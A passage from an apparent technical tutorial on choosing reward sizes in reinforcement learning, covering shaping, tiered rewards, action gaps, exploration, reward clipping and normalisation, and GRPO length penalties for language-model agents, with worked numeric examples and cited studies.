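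Another grid had four numbered flags that the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps for the whole task. The task has five legs, and the 0.5 reflects the assumption that the agent is on average halfway through the current one. If t is 40 and the agent has collected two flags, the potential is −20.

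Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy but does not ensure that the agent finds it. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this shaping leads to the same updates as starting the agent's value estimates at the potential and giving no extra reward. The potential therefore acts like a set of first guesses, which can be good or bad. Müller and Kudenko (2025) find in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial value estimates and on the task's own rewards.

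A poorly matched potential can make training worse. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on a method for safe reinforcement learning, tested an automatically generated potential in a small grid world. Learning became slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, notes that most successful robot learning has relied on simpler shaping rewards that, unlike potential-based ones, can change the optimal policy. When using these simpler rewards, the designer has to check their sizes.

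### Rewards for getting closer

The most common simple scheme rewards the agent for reducing its distance to a target. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) works out how large this reward can be in a grid with no obstacles inside its outer walls. The agent receives r whenever it gets closer and R when it arrives, and the discount factor γ is below 1.

They begin with an extreme case, in which two equally good targets stand in opposite corners. Every move then brings the agent closer to one of them and earns r, so r acts like a survival bonus. By the same condition as for that bonus, the agent takes a shortest path if

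r < R(1 − γ)

With only one target, stepping away earns nothing and stepping back earns r. This roughly doubles the limit on r, to R(1 − γ²)/γ. For γ = 0.99 and R = 10, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.2, which is also the limit for a repeated scanning bonus when the goal is one step away.

Levina and colleagues used r = 0.1 and R = 1000, which satisfies the stricter bound for any γ below 0.9999. They report that the agent found the shortest paths. But in the same experiments, a method that learned each leg separately settled on longer routes on one map, and scores in one simple task stopped slightly below the optimum. They don't explain why those scores fell short.

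Obstacles can lower the limit a great deal. Suppose the target is one step away but behind a wall, and the agent has to take 20 steps away from the target and then 21 towards it to get around the wall. At γ = 0.9 and R = 10, the formula for one target allows r up to 2.1. But the detour earns nothing for its first 20 steps, while pacing back and forth at the wall earns r every second step, so the detour is better only if r is below 0.04.

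Penalizing the agent for moving away removes most of the incentive to pace back and forth. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks, which are simulated navigation tasks, reward the agent in proportion to how much closer it gets to the goal, so a step away loses as much reward as a step closer gains. This matches potential-based shaping exactly only when there is no discounting, because it leaves out the discount factor γ. If a step closer gives a reward of 1, pacing back and forth forever returns 1 − γ + γ² − …, or 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, this is about 0.5, compared with about 50 when steps away aren't penalized.

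Levina and colleagues also tried a reward of minus the distance at every step. They proved that with a single target, this reward leads to a shortest path whatever the discount factor. But agents that had to visit two or three targets in order settled on suboptimal behaviour until the researchers raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 for two targets and 100,000 for three. The researchers did not establish the cause.

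The likely cause is that reaching one target switches the penalty to the next. Suppose the second target is 20 steps beyond the first, γ is 0.9, and the agent is one step from the first. If it steps onto the first target and then walks to the second, its return is about −101. If it stays one or two steps from the first target forever, its return is about −15. The agent therefore does better by never reaching the first target, unless the final reward is above about 700. A potential based on the total remaining distance through all the targets would avoid this.

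### Rewards in tiers

Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, take another approach. They sort states into tiers from worst to best and derive how far apart the rewards of the tiers have to be. With three tiers, the agent can be in an obstacle, in the background or at a goal, and obstacles and goals end the episode. The rewards must satisfy

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

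The middle term is the return from wandering in the background forever. It has to be higher than the return from hitting an obstacle and lower than the return from reaching a goal.

They prove that any optimal policy is then *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy dominates it. One policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at least one of these probabilities differs between the two policies at some point.

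The proof is based on how delay affects the return. If the agent reaches a goal one step later, the return changes by γᵗ(r_background − (1 − γ)r_goal), which is negative under the condition. Replacing r_goal with r_obstacle makes the expression positive, so hitting an obstacle later increases the return. A policy that dominated the optimal one would therefore have a higher return, which is impossible. The proof doesn't use the probabilities of moving between states, so the rule works even if the designer doesn't know how often moves go wrong.

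Putting the three rewards in the right order is not enough. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random reward functions for the textbook grid at γ = 0.9, all with the lowest reward for the bad exit and the highest for the good exit. The resulting policy was dominated in 90.5% of cases, though this share depends on how they drew the numbers. One example gives −1 for the bad exit, −0.9 for ordinary squares and 0 for the good exit. Wandering forever then returns −9, so the agent does better by taking the bad exit than by wandering.

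The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In another example, with rewards of −1, −0.1 and +1, wandering forever has exactly the same value as taking the bad exit, and the policy is still Pareto-optimal.

Even with this guarantee, a designer who cares which route the agent takes still has to work out the size of the step penalty. In the textbook grid, the long way round from G is safer but slower than the shortcut, and the size of the penalty determines which one the agent takes.

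### The cost of more tiers

With more than three tiers, a designer can give each completed subgoal its own tier. The rule becomes

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < r_k/(1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0

Tier k is the goal, and no reward is positive. One step in a tier has to cost more than staying in the next tier up forever. Each tier's reward must therefore be more than 10 times as negative as the next one's at γ = 0.9, and more than 100 times at γ = 0.99. With five tiers and a reward of −5 just below the goal, the smallest values that Zhou and colleagues' formula allows grow as follows:

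| Tier | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | −15 | −55 | −505 |
| 2 | −35 | −555 | −50,505 |
| 1 | −75 | −5,555 | −5,050,505 |

Neural networks learn badly from rewards spread this widely. If the designer scales the last column to lie between −1 and 0, the tier 4 reward becomes about −0.000001, which is almost indistinguishable from the reward for the goal.

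The rule also assumes that only the goal ends the episode. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the parcel robot's rewards follow the rule: −1.1 per step with an unscanned parcel, −0.1 per step with a scanned one and 0 for delivering a scanned one. The intended path returns −2.42. If delivering an unscanned parcel also ends the episode, with a reward of 0, the path without the scan returns −2.09, so the robot skips the scan. The designer has to treat unscanned delivery as an obstacle in its own tier, with a reward below −11.

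Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a ratchet, in which the agent climbs to higher tiers as fast as possible and avoids falling back. They treat all higher tiers as goals, although the agent can leave most of them. If climbing quickly makes a later fall unavoidable, an optimal agent will take a slower route.

They also compared how fast agents learned in the grid with four flags under three rewards: a six-tier reward, a plain penalty of 1 per step with +1 at the goal, and the same penalty with potential-based shaping that used the tier rewards as potentials. Agents learned fastest with the tiered reward. When all value estimates started at 0, they learned orders of magnitude more slowly with the shaped reward than with the plain penalty.

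The potentials in that test were negative, so with discounting the agent received extra reward for staying in the same tier. At γ = 0.9, the lowest tier has a potential of about −1,111, and each step there adds 111 to the reward. The agent loses this extra reward later, so the best policy is unchanged. But actions it has already tried have higher estimates than untried ones, which start at 0, so it explores very little. When the researchers started all estimates at 100,000, the shaped reward also encouraged exploration, but the tiered reward still did better. They say they did not set out to show that shaping is ineffective, and a potential closer to the true values might have done better.

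In three small navigation tasks with image input, neural-network agents also learned fastest with tiered rewards, although in one task agents with the shaped reward did better early on. More tiers generally helped in the small grid worlds. With neural networks, seven or nine tiers were best in a task with a key and a door, but using more than five slowed learning in a task with four rooms. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to scaling, which squeezed the upper tiers together. They had already set γ to 0.5 to limit this squeezing, and at that value a reward ten steps away counts for only 0.1% of its size.

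## Why a correct reward can still fail in training

The conditions so far determine which policy has the highest expected return. A training program has to estimate these returns from the trajectories the agent has tried. An agent can therefore miss the intended path even when that path has the highest expected return, and reward functions with the same optimal policy can differ greatly in how well an agent learns from them.

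### The action gap

In the original corridor, the parcel robot starts with the scanning station two metres to its left and the office three metres to its right. It earns 10 for delivering a scanned parcel and 6 for an unscanned one. The table shows the undiscounted value of three possible first actions if the robot acts optimally afterwards. Scanning at the starting point only wastes a step.

| Step penalty | Move left | Scan on the spot | Move right | Action gap |
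|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | **9.60** | 9.55 | 9.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | **6.00** | 5.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | **4.00** | 3.25 | 3.75 | 0.25 |

Moving left is always best, but a learning agent compares estimates of these values. If every estimate is off by less than half the action gap, the best action still has the highest estimate. Errors below 0.25 therefore don't change the robot's choice when the penalty is 0.5, but errors just above 0.025 can make it choose the wrong action when the penalty is 0.05.

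*Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) used this to explain why agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. It also noted that choosing the wrong action loses little return when the gap is very small. In its example, a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, the estimation error after k rounds of calculation shrank like γᵏ, while the return lost through wrong actions shrank like γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the error to about 8% of its original size and the loss to about 1%.

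A mistake that lowers the agent's return only slightly can still matter a lot to the designer. With a penalty of 0.05, the robot's most likely mistake is to waste a step. With a penalty of 0.75, its most likely mistake is to skip the scan, which lowers its return by only 0.25 but means that somebody has to enter the parcel by hand.

### Choosing rewards for a large gap

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), Sowerby, Zhou and Littman measured how much correct reward functions differ in practice. They chose a target policy for the textbook grid with the +1 and −1 exits, then drew about 10 million random reward functions, each with a reward between −1 and 1 for every state. Only about 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, made the target policy optimal.

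They trained an agent on each of these 5,000 reward functions for 10,000 steps with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with one value estimate for every action in every state. They then counted the steps on which the target policy's action had the highest estimate. The counts differed greatly between reward functions, although they all lead to the same policy in the end.

Their method for finding a good reward function is a linear program, which maximises one quantity subject to linear inequalities. It chooses the rewards and a margin δ so that δ is as large as possible while

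Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ for every state s and every other action a

These are the inequalities for an optimal policy, with a margin δ added. Every reward must stay between −1 and 1, because otherwise the program could increase δ without limit by scaling up all the rewards.

For the parcel robot, suppose the rewards of 10 and 6 are fixed and only the step penalty c can change. A pointless scan lowers the return by c, so δ can be at most c. One metre from the office, going back to scan is worth 4 − 9c more than delivering the unscanned parcel, so δ can also be at most 4 − 9c. These limits are equal at c = 0.4, which gives a gap of at least 0.4 in every state. That penalty is close to the upper limit of 0.44 for the intended policy. A penalty of 0.22 would allow for a longer corridor but would roughly halve the smallest gap.

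Sowerby and colleagues also wanted rewards that require little looking ahead. They define the *subjective discount* of a reward function as the smallest discount factor for which the target policy is optimal at that value and at every value up to the γ used in training. Without a step penalty, the parcel robot's rewards of 10 and 6 have a subjective discount of about 0.945. With a lower discount factor, a robot one metre from the office would deliver the parcel unscanned.

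Reward functions with a low subjective discount generally led to faster learning, though not always. The linear program therefore applies each inequality twice, once at the training γ and once at a lower discount factor. For the grid, the lowest subjective discount among the random rewards was about 0.55, while the linear program's reward had one of almost 0.

The program's rewards for the grid were −0.0223 per step, +0.6119 for the good exit and −1 for the bad one. Over 100,000 steps, agents took 88,364 correct actions on average with these rewards, compared with 83,666 with the textbook's −0.04, +1 and −1. If the program's rewards are rescaled so that the good exit is +1, the step reward becomes −0.036 and the bad exit becomes −1.63, so the main change from the textbook is a larger penalty for the bad exit. Agents learned fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, not at the lowest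 possible one.

### When subgoal rewards slow learning

The same paper compares several rewards on a chain of 60 states, where the agent starts at the left end and must reach the right end. The training γ is 0.95.

| Reward | Smallest action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| +1 at the goal | 0.0024 | None |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 | 0.925 |
| +1 at the goal, −1 for other states | 0.0509 | 0.924 |
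| The same, but −0.7 at every third state | Not given | 0.951 |
| Subgoal rewards that rise towards the goal | Not given | 0.823 |
| A separate reward for every state | Not given | 0.213 |

The first reward has no subjective discount because the researchers required a gap of at least 0.01.

The fourth reward treats 19 states along the chain as subgoals and penalizes them slightly less than the other states. Agents learned more slowly with it than with no subgoal rewards. A calculation suggests that this is because the intended path is only slightly better than a loop. From the first subgoal, walking to the goal returns about −17.0, while pacing forever between that subgoal and a neighbouring state returns about −17.1. The agent needs very accurate estimates to distinguish the two.

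Agents learned much faster when the subgoal rewards rose along the chain. Giving every state its own reward also worked well when the linear program chose the rewards. It kept all the intermediate rewards negative so that none would be more attractive than the goal. A second reward function that also gave every state its own reward, but was chosen to have an action gap near 0, did much worse.

The method requires the target policy and the probabilities of moving between states, and a designer who already has both hardly needs the agent to learn. Its practical use is in the patterns that Sowerby and colleagues found with it. They tested these patterns mainly with Q-learning in small environments, so the patterns may not carry over to agents that use neural networks.

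### How a step penalty makes an agent explore

On the chain, a reward of −1 per step gives an action gap 20 times as large as a reward of +1 at the goal. A wrong move in the leftmost state wastes one step. With the step penalty, this lowers the discounted return by 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. With the goal reward, it delays the +1 by one step, which lowers the discounted return by only 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0024.

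A goal reward of 20 would close this difference. But Q-learning that starts with all its estimates at 0 makes the same choices whether the goal reward is 1 or 20, because the larger reward just multiplies every estimate by 20. So the larger gap can't explain why agents learn faster with the step penalty.

The explanation comes from *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993), which studies how long an agent takes to reach a goal for the first time in a deterministic environment. The agent starts with every estimate at 0 and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If only the goal gives a reward, every estimate stays at 0 until the agent gets there. The estimates therefore hold no record of what the agent has tried, and if it breaks ties at random, it moves at random until it reaches the goal.

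Suppose a corridor requires 20 correct moves in a row, and in each position one of the two actions sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses actions at random then takes about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the end. In general, this time can grow exponentially with the number of states.

With a reward of −1 per step, the agent's estimate for the first action it tries in a state drops to −1. When it returns to that state, it picks an untried action, whose estimate is still 0. The worst-case number of steps to reach the goal then grows only with the cube of the number of states. Koenig and Simmons also prove in *Exploration with and without a Map* that no method that starts without knowledge of the world has a worst case that grows more slowly, although learning a map helps in some worlds.

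The result depends on the starting estimates. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) shows that a reward of 1 at the goal also gives cubic growth if the estimates start at 1. The agent needs *optimistic* starting estimates, at least as high as the best return it could get, so that trying an action lowers that action's estimate. In a task with a step penalty and no positive rewards, a starting estimate of 0 is optimistic.

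Starting estimates that are too low have the opposite effect. Actions the agent has tried look better than untried ones, so it repeats them, as it did with the shaped reward in the grid with four flags. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives a related example, in which starting estimates of 0 are too low under a goal reward and too high after potential-based shaping. The number of episodes needed is exponential in the first case and polynomial in the second.

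Chance outcomes also weaken the guarantee, because a good action may turn out badly at first, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never try it again. Neural networks add another difficulty, because training on one state also changes the estimates for others, including those for actions the agent hasn't tried.

Still, a step penalty can help in practice. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), an agent had to drive a car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. The researchers returned the agent to its starting point at various rates, which was meant to help it find the goal. With a reward of −1 per step, the reset rate made little difference, though the highest rates did slightly worse. They conclude that exploration was no longer the main limit on learning.

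### Settling on the shortcut

The parcel robot has positive rewards, so starting its estimates at 0 is not optimistic. Suppose it uses the same greedy method with a step penalty of 0.5, and it first reaches the office with an unscanned parcel. The estimate for its last move becomes 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, which is higher than the 0 of any untried action. Over the next few episodes, this value spreads back to the starting point, where the estimate for moving right reaches 4.5. The true value of moving left is 6, but its estimate is still 0 or lower. The robot then drives straight to the office in every episode and never learns the value of scanning.

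Random exploration helps very slowly. Suppose the robot picks one of its four actions at random on 10% of its steps, so each action comes up by chance 2.5% of the time. Once the robot has learned to head right from every position, it has to pick left, left and scan by chance, which happens about once in 64,000 episodes. It still has to get the scanned parcel to the office after that.

The designer has several ways to prevent this:

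- She can start all estimates at 10, so that the robot keeps trying other actions until it has found the best path.
- She can start some episodes at the scanning station, where the robot needs only one lucky choice instead of three.
- She can lower the reward for an unscanned delivery from 6 to 0. The shortcut then returns −1.5, so untried actions look better, and the robot keeps searching until it has scanned and delivered a parcel.

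The last option also raises the limit on the step penalty from 0.8 to 2. A large reward for a second-best outcome can therefore hurt training even if the intended path earns more, because it encourages the agent to stop exploring.

An agent may find the reward during training and still not learn to reach it reliably. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested agents in DeepSea, a grid in which the reward lies at the end of one long sequence of moves. At depth 12, a neural-network agent found the reward in all 15 runs and succeeded in 89% of episodes at the end of training. At depth 14, it found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its success rate at the end of training, summarised over the runs, was 0.

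### What reward size does to a neural network

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can stop a neural network from learning that policy. A network that estimates values usually learns by reducing the squared error between its estimate v and a target y. Each update is proportional to y − v, so rewards 1,000 times as large produce updates about 1,000 times as large early in training. Many algorithms also scale a policy network's updates by the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turned out than the agent expected. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), very large advantages make policy updates too aggressive, while tiny ones make them vanish.

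Luo tested this in Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. The learning algorithm was A2C, which trains a policy network and a value network together. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play:

| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Pop-Art, which rescales value estimates, solved the problem only for large rewards. Luo doesn't isolate the reason training still failed with small ones. It may be the fixed bonus for random choices, which could outweigh rewards a thousandth of their normal size.

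The effect of reward scale depends on the task. With rewards at a tenth of their normal size, A2C did as well as it had at full size in a miniature version of the video game Breakout. In a miniature Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, A2C kept less than 1% of its normal performance. Luo also tested Disco103, a learning rule discovered by a computer search, which carries a memory of its training so far. On Catch, the rule scored at least 0.8 with reward multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. With its memory held at zero, it reached that score only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

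Scale also matters when rewards grow with the size of the problem. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained a network to adjust the settings of an optimisation program. For problems of size 100, dividing the rewards by the problem size raised the rate at which training found good policies from 0.05 to 0.29. But the best policies appeared early, and performance got much worse later in training.

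A large difference can also hide a small one. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied agents that learn small corrections to an existing controller. The value network barely reacted to these corrections until normalisation was added inside it. A very large penalty for a forbidden state may hide the differences between safe routes in the same way, as widely spaced tier rewards can.

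### Clipping can change the best path

Clipping rewards is a simple way to keep them in a range that suits a network, and early deep reinforcement learning programs for Atari games did this. They set any reward above 1 to 1 and any below −1 to −1. Unlike dividing every reward by the same number, clipping changes the ratios between rewards.

For the parcel robot with a step penalty of 0.5, the last step of the intended path gives 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, and the last step of the shortcut gives 5.5. Clipping turns both into 1:

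| Course of action | Original return | Every reward ÷ 10 | Every reward clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, then deliver | **6** | **0.6** | −2.5 |
| Deliver unscanned | 4.5 | 0.45 | **0** |
| Call staff | −5.5 | −0.55 | −1 |

After clipping, the shortcut has the highest return, and the intended path has an even lower return than calling staff. More training cannot fix this, because the robot no longer receives any extra reward for scanning. A designer who uses a ready-made training program should check whether it clips rewards and, if it does, calculate the returns from the clipped values.

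Compressing the rewards is gentler but can have the same effect. The *symlog* function replaces a positive reward x with ln(1 + x) and a negative one with −ln(1 − x), so 10 becomes about 2.4 and 1,000 becomes about 6.9. If the designer applies it to every reward, the intended path returns about −0.5 and the shortcut about 1.1.

Symlog is safer when it compresses only the numbers the network has to predict and leaves the rewards unchanged. The program then reverses the compression before comparing actions. Luo describes a similar scheme based on square roots and shows that reversing it recovers a single target exactly.

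Chance outcomes can still cause errors. Suppose one action earns 10 or 0 with equal probability and another always earns 4. If the network learns the average of the compressed outcomes, reversing the compression gives about 2.3 for the first action instead of 5, so the agent would choose the second. A program can avoid this by predicting the probability of each outcome, reversing the compression, and then taking the average.

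### Normalising rewards and values

Normalisation adjusts the scale automatically from recent data. Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ and spread σ of the targets for its value estimates. The network outputs a normalised number n, which the program converts to the value estimate σn + μ. When the mean and spread change to μ′ and σ′, the program multiplies the last layer's weights by σ/σ′ and replaces that layer's offset b with (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′, which leaves every value estimate unchanged. Pop-Art changes only the units in which the network learns, so it doesn't change which path is best.

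Normalising each reward separately is riskier if the program also subtracts the mean. If the step penalty is 0.5 and a parcel robot always takes the shortcut, it earns 4.5 in three steps, a mean of 1.5 per step. Subtracting 1.5 from every reward raises the effective step penalty to 2, above the limit of 0.8. Even if the robot scanned every parcel, subtracting its mean reward of 0.75 would raise the penalty to 1.25, which is still above the limit, so the shortcut would again be better.

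A program can instead normalise returns or advantages. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that normalising returns makes a standard policy-training method insensitive to multiplying the rewards or adding a constant to them. The result covers an added constant only if it changes every return by the same amount, which it doesn't when episodes differ in length.

Advantages also need normalising because their scale shifts during training. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), it changes as the policy changes and depends on whether rewards are sparse, dense or clipped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that the mean and spread are unreliable when a program calculates them from small batches. (Language-model training often calculates them within a group of attempts at the same task.)

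Recent results don't support normalising rewards by default. *K-Score* (2026) notes that running averages become a problem when the distribution of rewards changes during training, as it usually does while an agent improves. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), the choice of reward normalisation made little difference in tasks with continuous movement. In Craftax-Classic, a survival and crafting game, normalising throughout training clearly hurt what the agents learned, and phasing it in or out on a schedule worked better.

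### Do theoretically better rewards work better?

*Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward that ranks trajectories correctly also improves learning. The tasks came from nine types of problem in a 2023 planning competition, such as transporting goods and pushing boxes. Solutions were to be judged first by how many subgoals they satisfied, then by how short they were.

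They trained networks with the same algorithm and settings on nine different signals, with three runs each. Eight of the signals can violate this order of preference. The ninth, *order-preserving decay*, gives the change in the number of completed subgoals plus a small term that favours shorter solutions. The shares of problems solved, averaged over the nine types, were:

| Training signal | Problems solved |
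|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | 41.6% |
| Reward only at the end | 40.4% |
| Change in completed subgoals | 39.5% |
| Reward only at the end, with a step penalty | 39.1% |
| Order-preserving decay | 38.9% |
| Change in completed subgoals, with a step penalty | 38.6% |
| New best number of subgoals | 32.6% |
| Relative change in completed subgoals | 28.1% |
| Preferences between pairs of trajectories | 23.5% |

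The order-preserving reward was best on two of the nine types but fifth overall, though the top six were within three percentage points of one another. Potential-based shaping solved the most problems but often produced much longer solutions. Shuhailo and colleagues attribute the poor result for preferences between trajectories mainly to having too few trajectories to compare.

They suggest that the order-preserving reward struggled because many steps don't increase the number of completed subgoals. Its small action gap may be another reason. Without discounting, its extra terms add up to δ/(n + 1) − δ for a solution of n steps, where δ must be less than 1 because subgoals are counted in whole numbers. A solution of 100 steps therefore earns less than 0.0001 more than one of 101 steps. The reward ranks the two correctly, but a network is unlikely to estimate their values accurately enough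 to tell them apart.

Shuhailo and colleagues caution that other planning problems may be more sensitive to the choice of reward. They used only one learning algorithm and tested the agents on the same problems they had trained on.

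## Reward sizes in training language-model agents

A language-model agent writes text, some of which calls tools such as a search engine or a command line. Each word or word fragment it writes (a *token*) is an action. The reward usually arrives only at the end, for example when a program runs hidden tests on the agent's code. Designers often add a small penalty for long answers or tool calls, and the training method then changes the effect of the reward and penalty sizes.

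### Scoring attempts against each other

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, describe the widely used method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It has five steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, often 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each one.
4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how far apart they are.
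5. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive score more likely and those of attempts with a negative score less likely.

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for fixing a bug and loses a small penalty for each tool call. Four attempts all fix the bug, with one to four calls:

| Tool calls | Reward, penalty 0.01 | Score | Reward, penalty 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | +1.34 | 0 | +1.34 |
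| 2 | 0.98 | +0.45 | −1 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −0.45 | −2 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.96 | −1.34 | −3 | −1.34 |

A penalty 100 times larger gives the same scores, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. Two of the four successful attempts also become less likely. Li and colleagues prove that when nearly every attempt in a group succeeds, any length penalty, however small, gives some successful attempt a score of zero or less.

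In a group with both successes and failures, the size of the penalty matters again. Suppose the agent fixes the bug after 10 calls in one attempt and after 20 in another, gives up at once in a third, and fails after 10 calls in a fourth. The scores are:

| Attempt | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds after 10 calls | +1.10 | +1.41 | +1.00 | +0.45 |
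| Succeeds after 20 calls | +0.88 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.34 |
| Gives up at once | −0.88 | 0 | +1.00 | +1.34 |
| Fails after 10 calls | −1.10 | −1.41 | −1.00 | −0.45 |

At a penalty of 0.05 per call, giving up without making a call earns the same total reward, 0, as fixing the bug in 20 calls. This limit comes from the same formula as the parcel robot's limit on the step penalty, (1 − 0)/(20 − 0). If 20 calls fix the bug only one time in ten, the limit falls to 0.1/20 = 0.005, so the agent can learn to give up on hard tasks under a penalty that is safe on easy ones.

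The two tables also show that the same small penalty can have very different effects. At 0.01 per call, one extra call lowers the score by 0.89 in the first group but by only about 0.02 in the second.

Other small differences grow in the same way. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two attempts per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference, so rewards of 1 and 0.99 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a case from training recommendation models, where the reward for an item was the share of 40 people who had named it. When only one attempt in a group hit a named item, it got the same score whether one person or all 40 had named that item. One model's training diverged under this reward, but another model trained well with a control on length. The paper calls the problem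 a worst case. With eight attempts and rewards of only 0 and 1, the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes two well-known variants of GRPO. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the scores in the first table would be ±0.015 and ±0.005, and a larger penalty would have a proportionally larger effect. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, where a penalty alone would otherwise decide the scores.

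Leaving out the division weakens learning from rare successes. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that this omission shrinks the score of a lone success by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of 8, and by up to about 10 in groups of 64 to 128.

### Penalties for long answers

Models trained to reason tend to write more and more, which takes time and money. The simplest remedy is to subtract λ times the answer's length from the reward. This also gives shorter wrong answers a higher reward, so the model can raise its reward without solving anything. Li and colleagues report that every value of λ they tried shortened the answers quickly and badly damaged performance.

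They compared several alternatives on two sets of mathematics problems, the hard AIME 2024 competition and the easier MATH-500. In the rules below, ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ the group's mean length, σ the standard deviation of the lengths, and s a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A wrong answer earns 0.

| Reward for a correct answer | AIME score | AIME tokens | MATH-500 score | MATH-500 tokens |
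|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| 1, with a cut-off at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| 1 − 0.2 × s((ℓ − ℓ̄)/σ) | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| 1/(1 + 0.33 × ℓ/ℓ̄) | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The fixed cut-off saved the most tokens on the hard problems but lowered the score on them by 8.5 points, because some of them need a long answer. The third rule failed on the easy problems instead. When a model is confident, its answers are nearly the same length, so σ is tiny and a few extra tokens bring almost the full penalty. Li and colleagues show an answer in which the model had cut so many steps that its reasoning no longer made sense.

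The last rule, GR³, is their own and multiplies the success reward instead of subtracting from it. A correct answer of average length earns 0.75 and one of twice that length earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so it cannot gain by being short. They set the strength of the length penalty to 0.33, the largest value at which a correct answer of average length almost always kept a score of at least zero, and discarded groups in which every answer was correct because the condition fails there. They ran the rival methods themselves, so these figures need an independent check.

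The reward for a long correct answer has to stay well above the reward for a wrong one. *ExpThink* (2026) tested this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When correct answers that were too long earned 0, the same as wrong ones, the model learned to write short and mostly wrong answers. Its accuracy fell to 7.9% on AIME 2024 and 43.6% on MATH-500, far below its level before training. A reward of 0.3 for overlong correct answers recovered only part of the loss. Raising that reward from the default of 0.5 to 0.7 improved accuracy by 2 to 7 points on most tests, but answers became more than 50% longer.

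### Adding rewards before or after normalising

A designer can also give a separate reward for brevity. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Adding the two rewards before normalising loses information. In a group of two attempts, totals of 0 and 1 give the same normalised scores as totals of 0 and 2, although the second pair differs on both rewards and the first on only one.

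Their method normalises each reward across the group first and then adds the scores. They tested both methods with two versions of the brevity reward. The results on AIME were:

| Brevity reward | Accuracy, added first | Over 4,000 tokens | Accuracy, normalised first | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for short correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

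Before training, the model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were over the length limit. Rewarding any short answer therefore reduced accuracy. When short answers were rewarded only if correct, with separate normalisation, accuracy rose by 2.3 points and most answers still came under the limit.

Changing the weight of the unconditional brevity reward had much less effect. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of answers that were too long, which clearly rose only at 0.25. When the rewards are added before normalising, arithmetic explains part of this, because the weight cancels in the division if the attempts in a group are all correct or all wrong. But the weight had just as little effect when the program applied it after normalising. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that staying short is much easier than being right, so the model learns it first.

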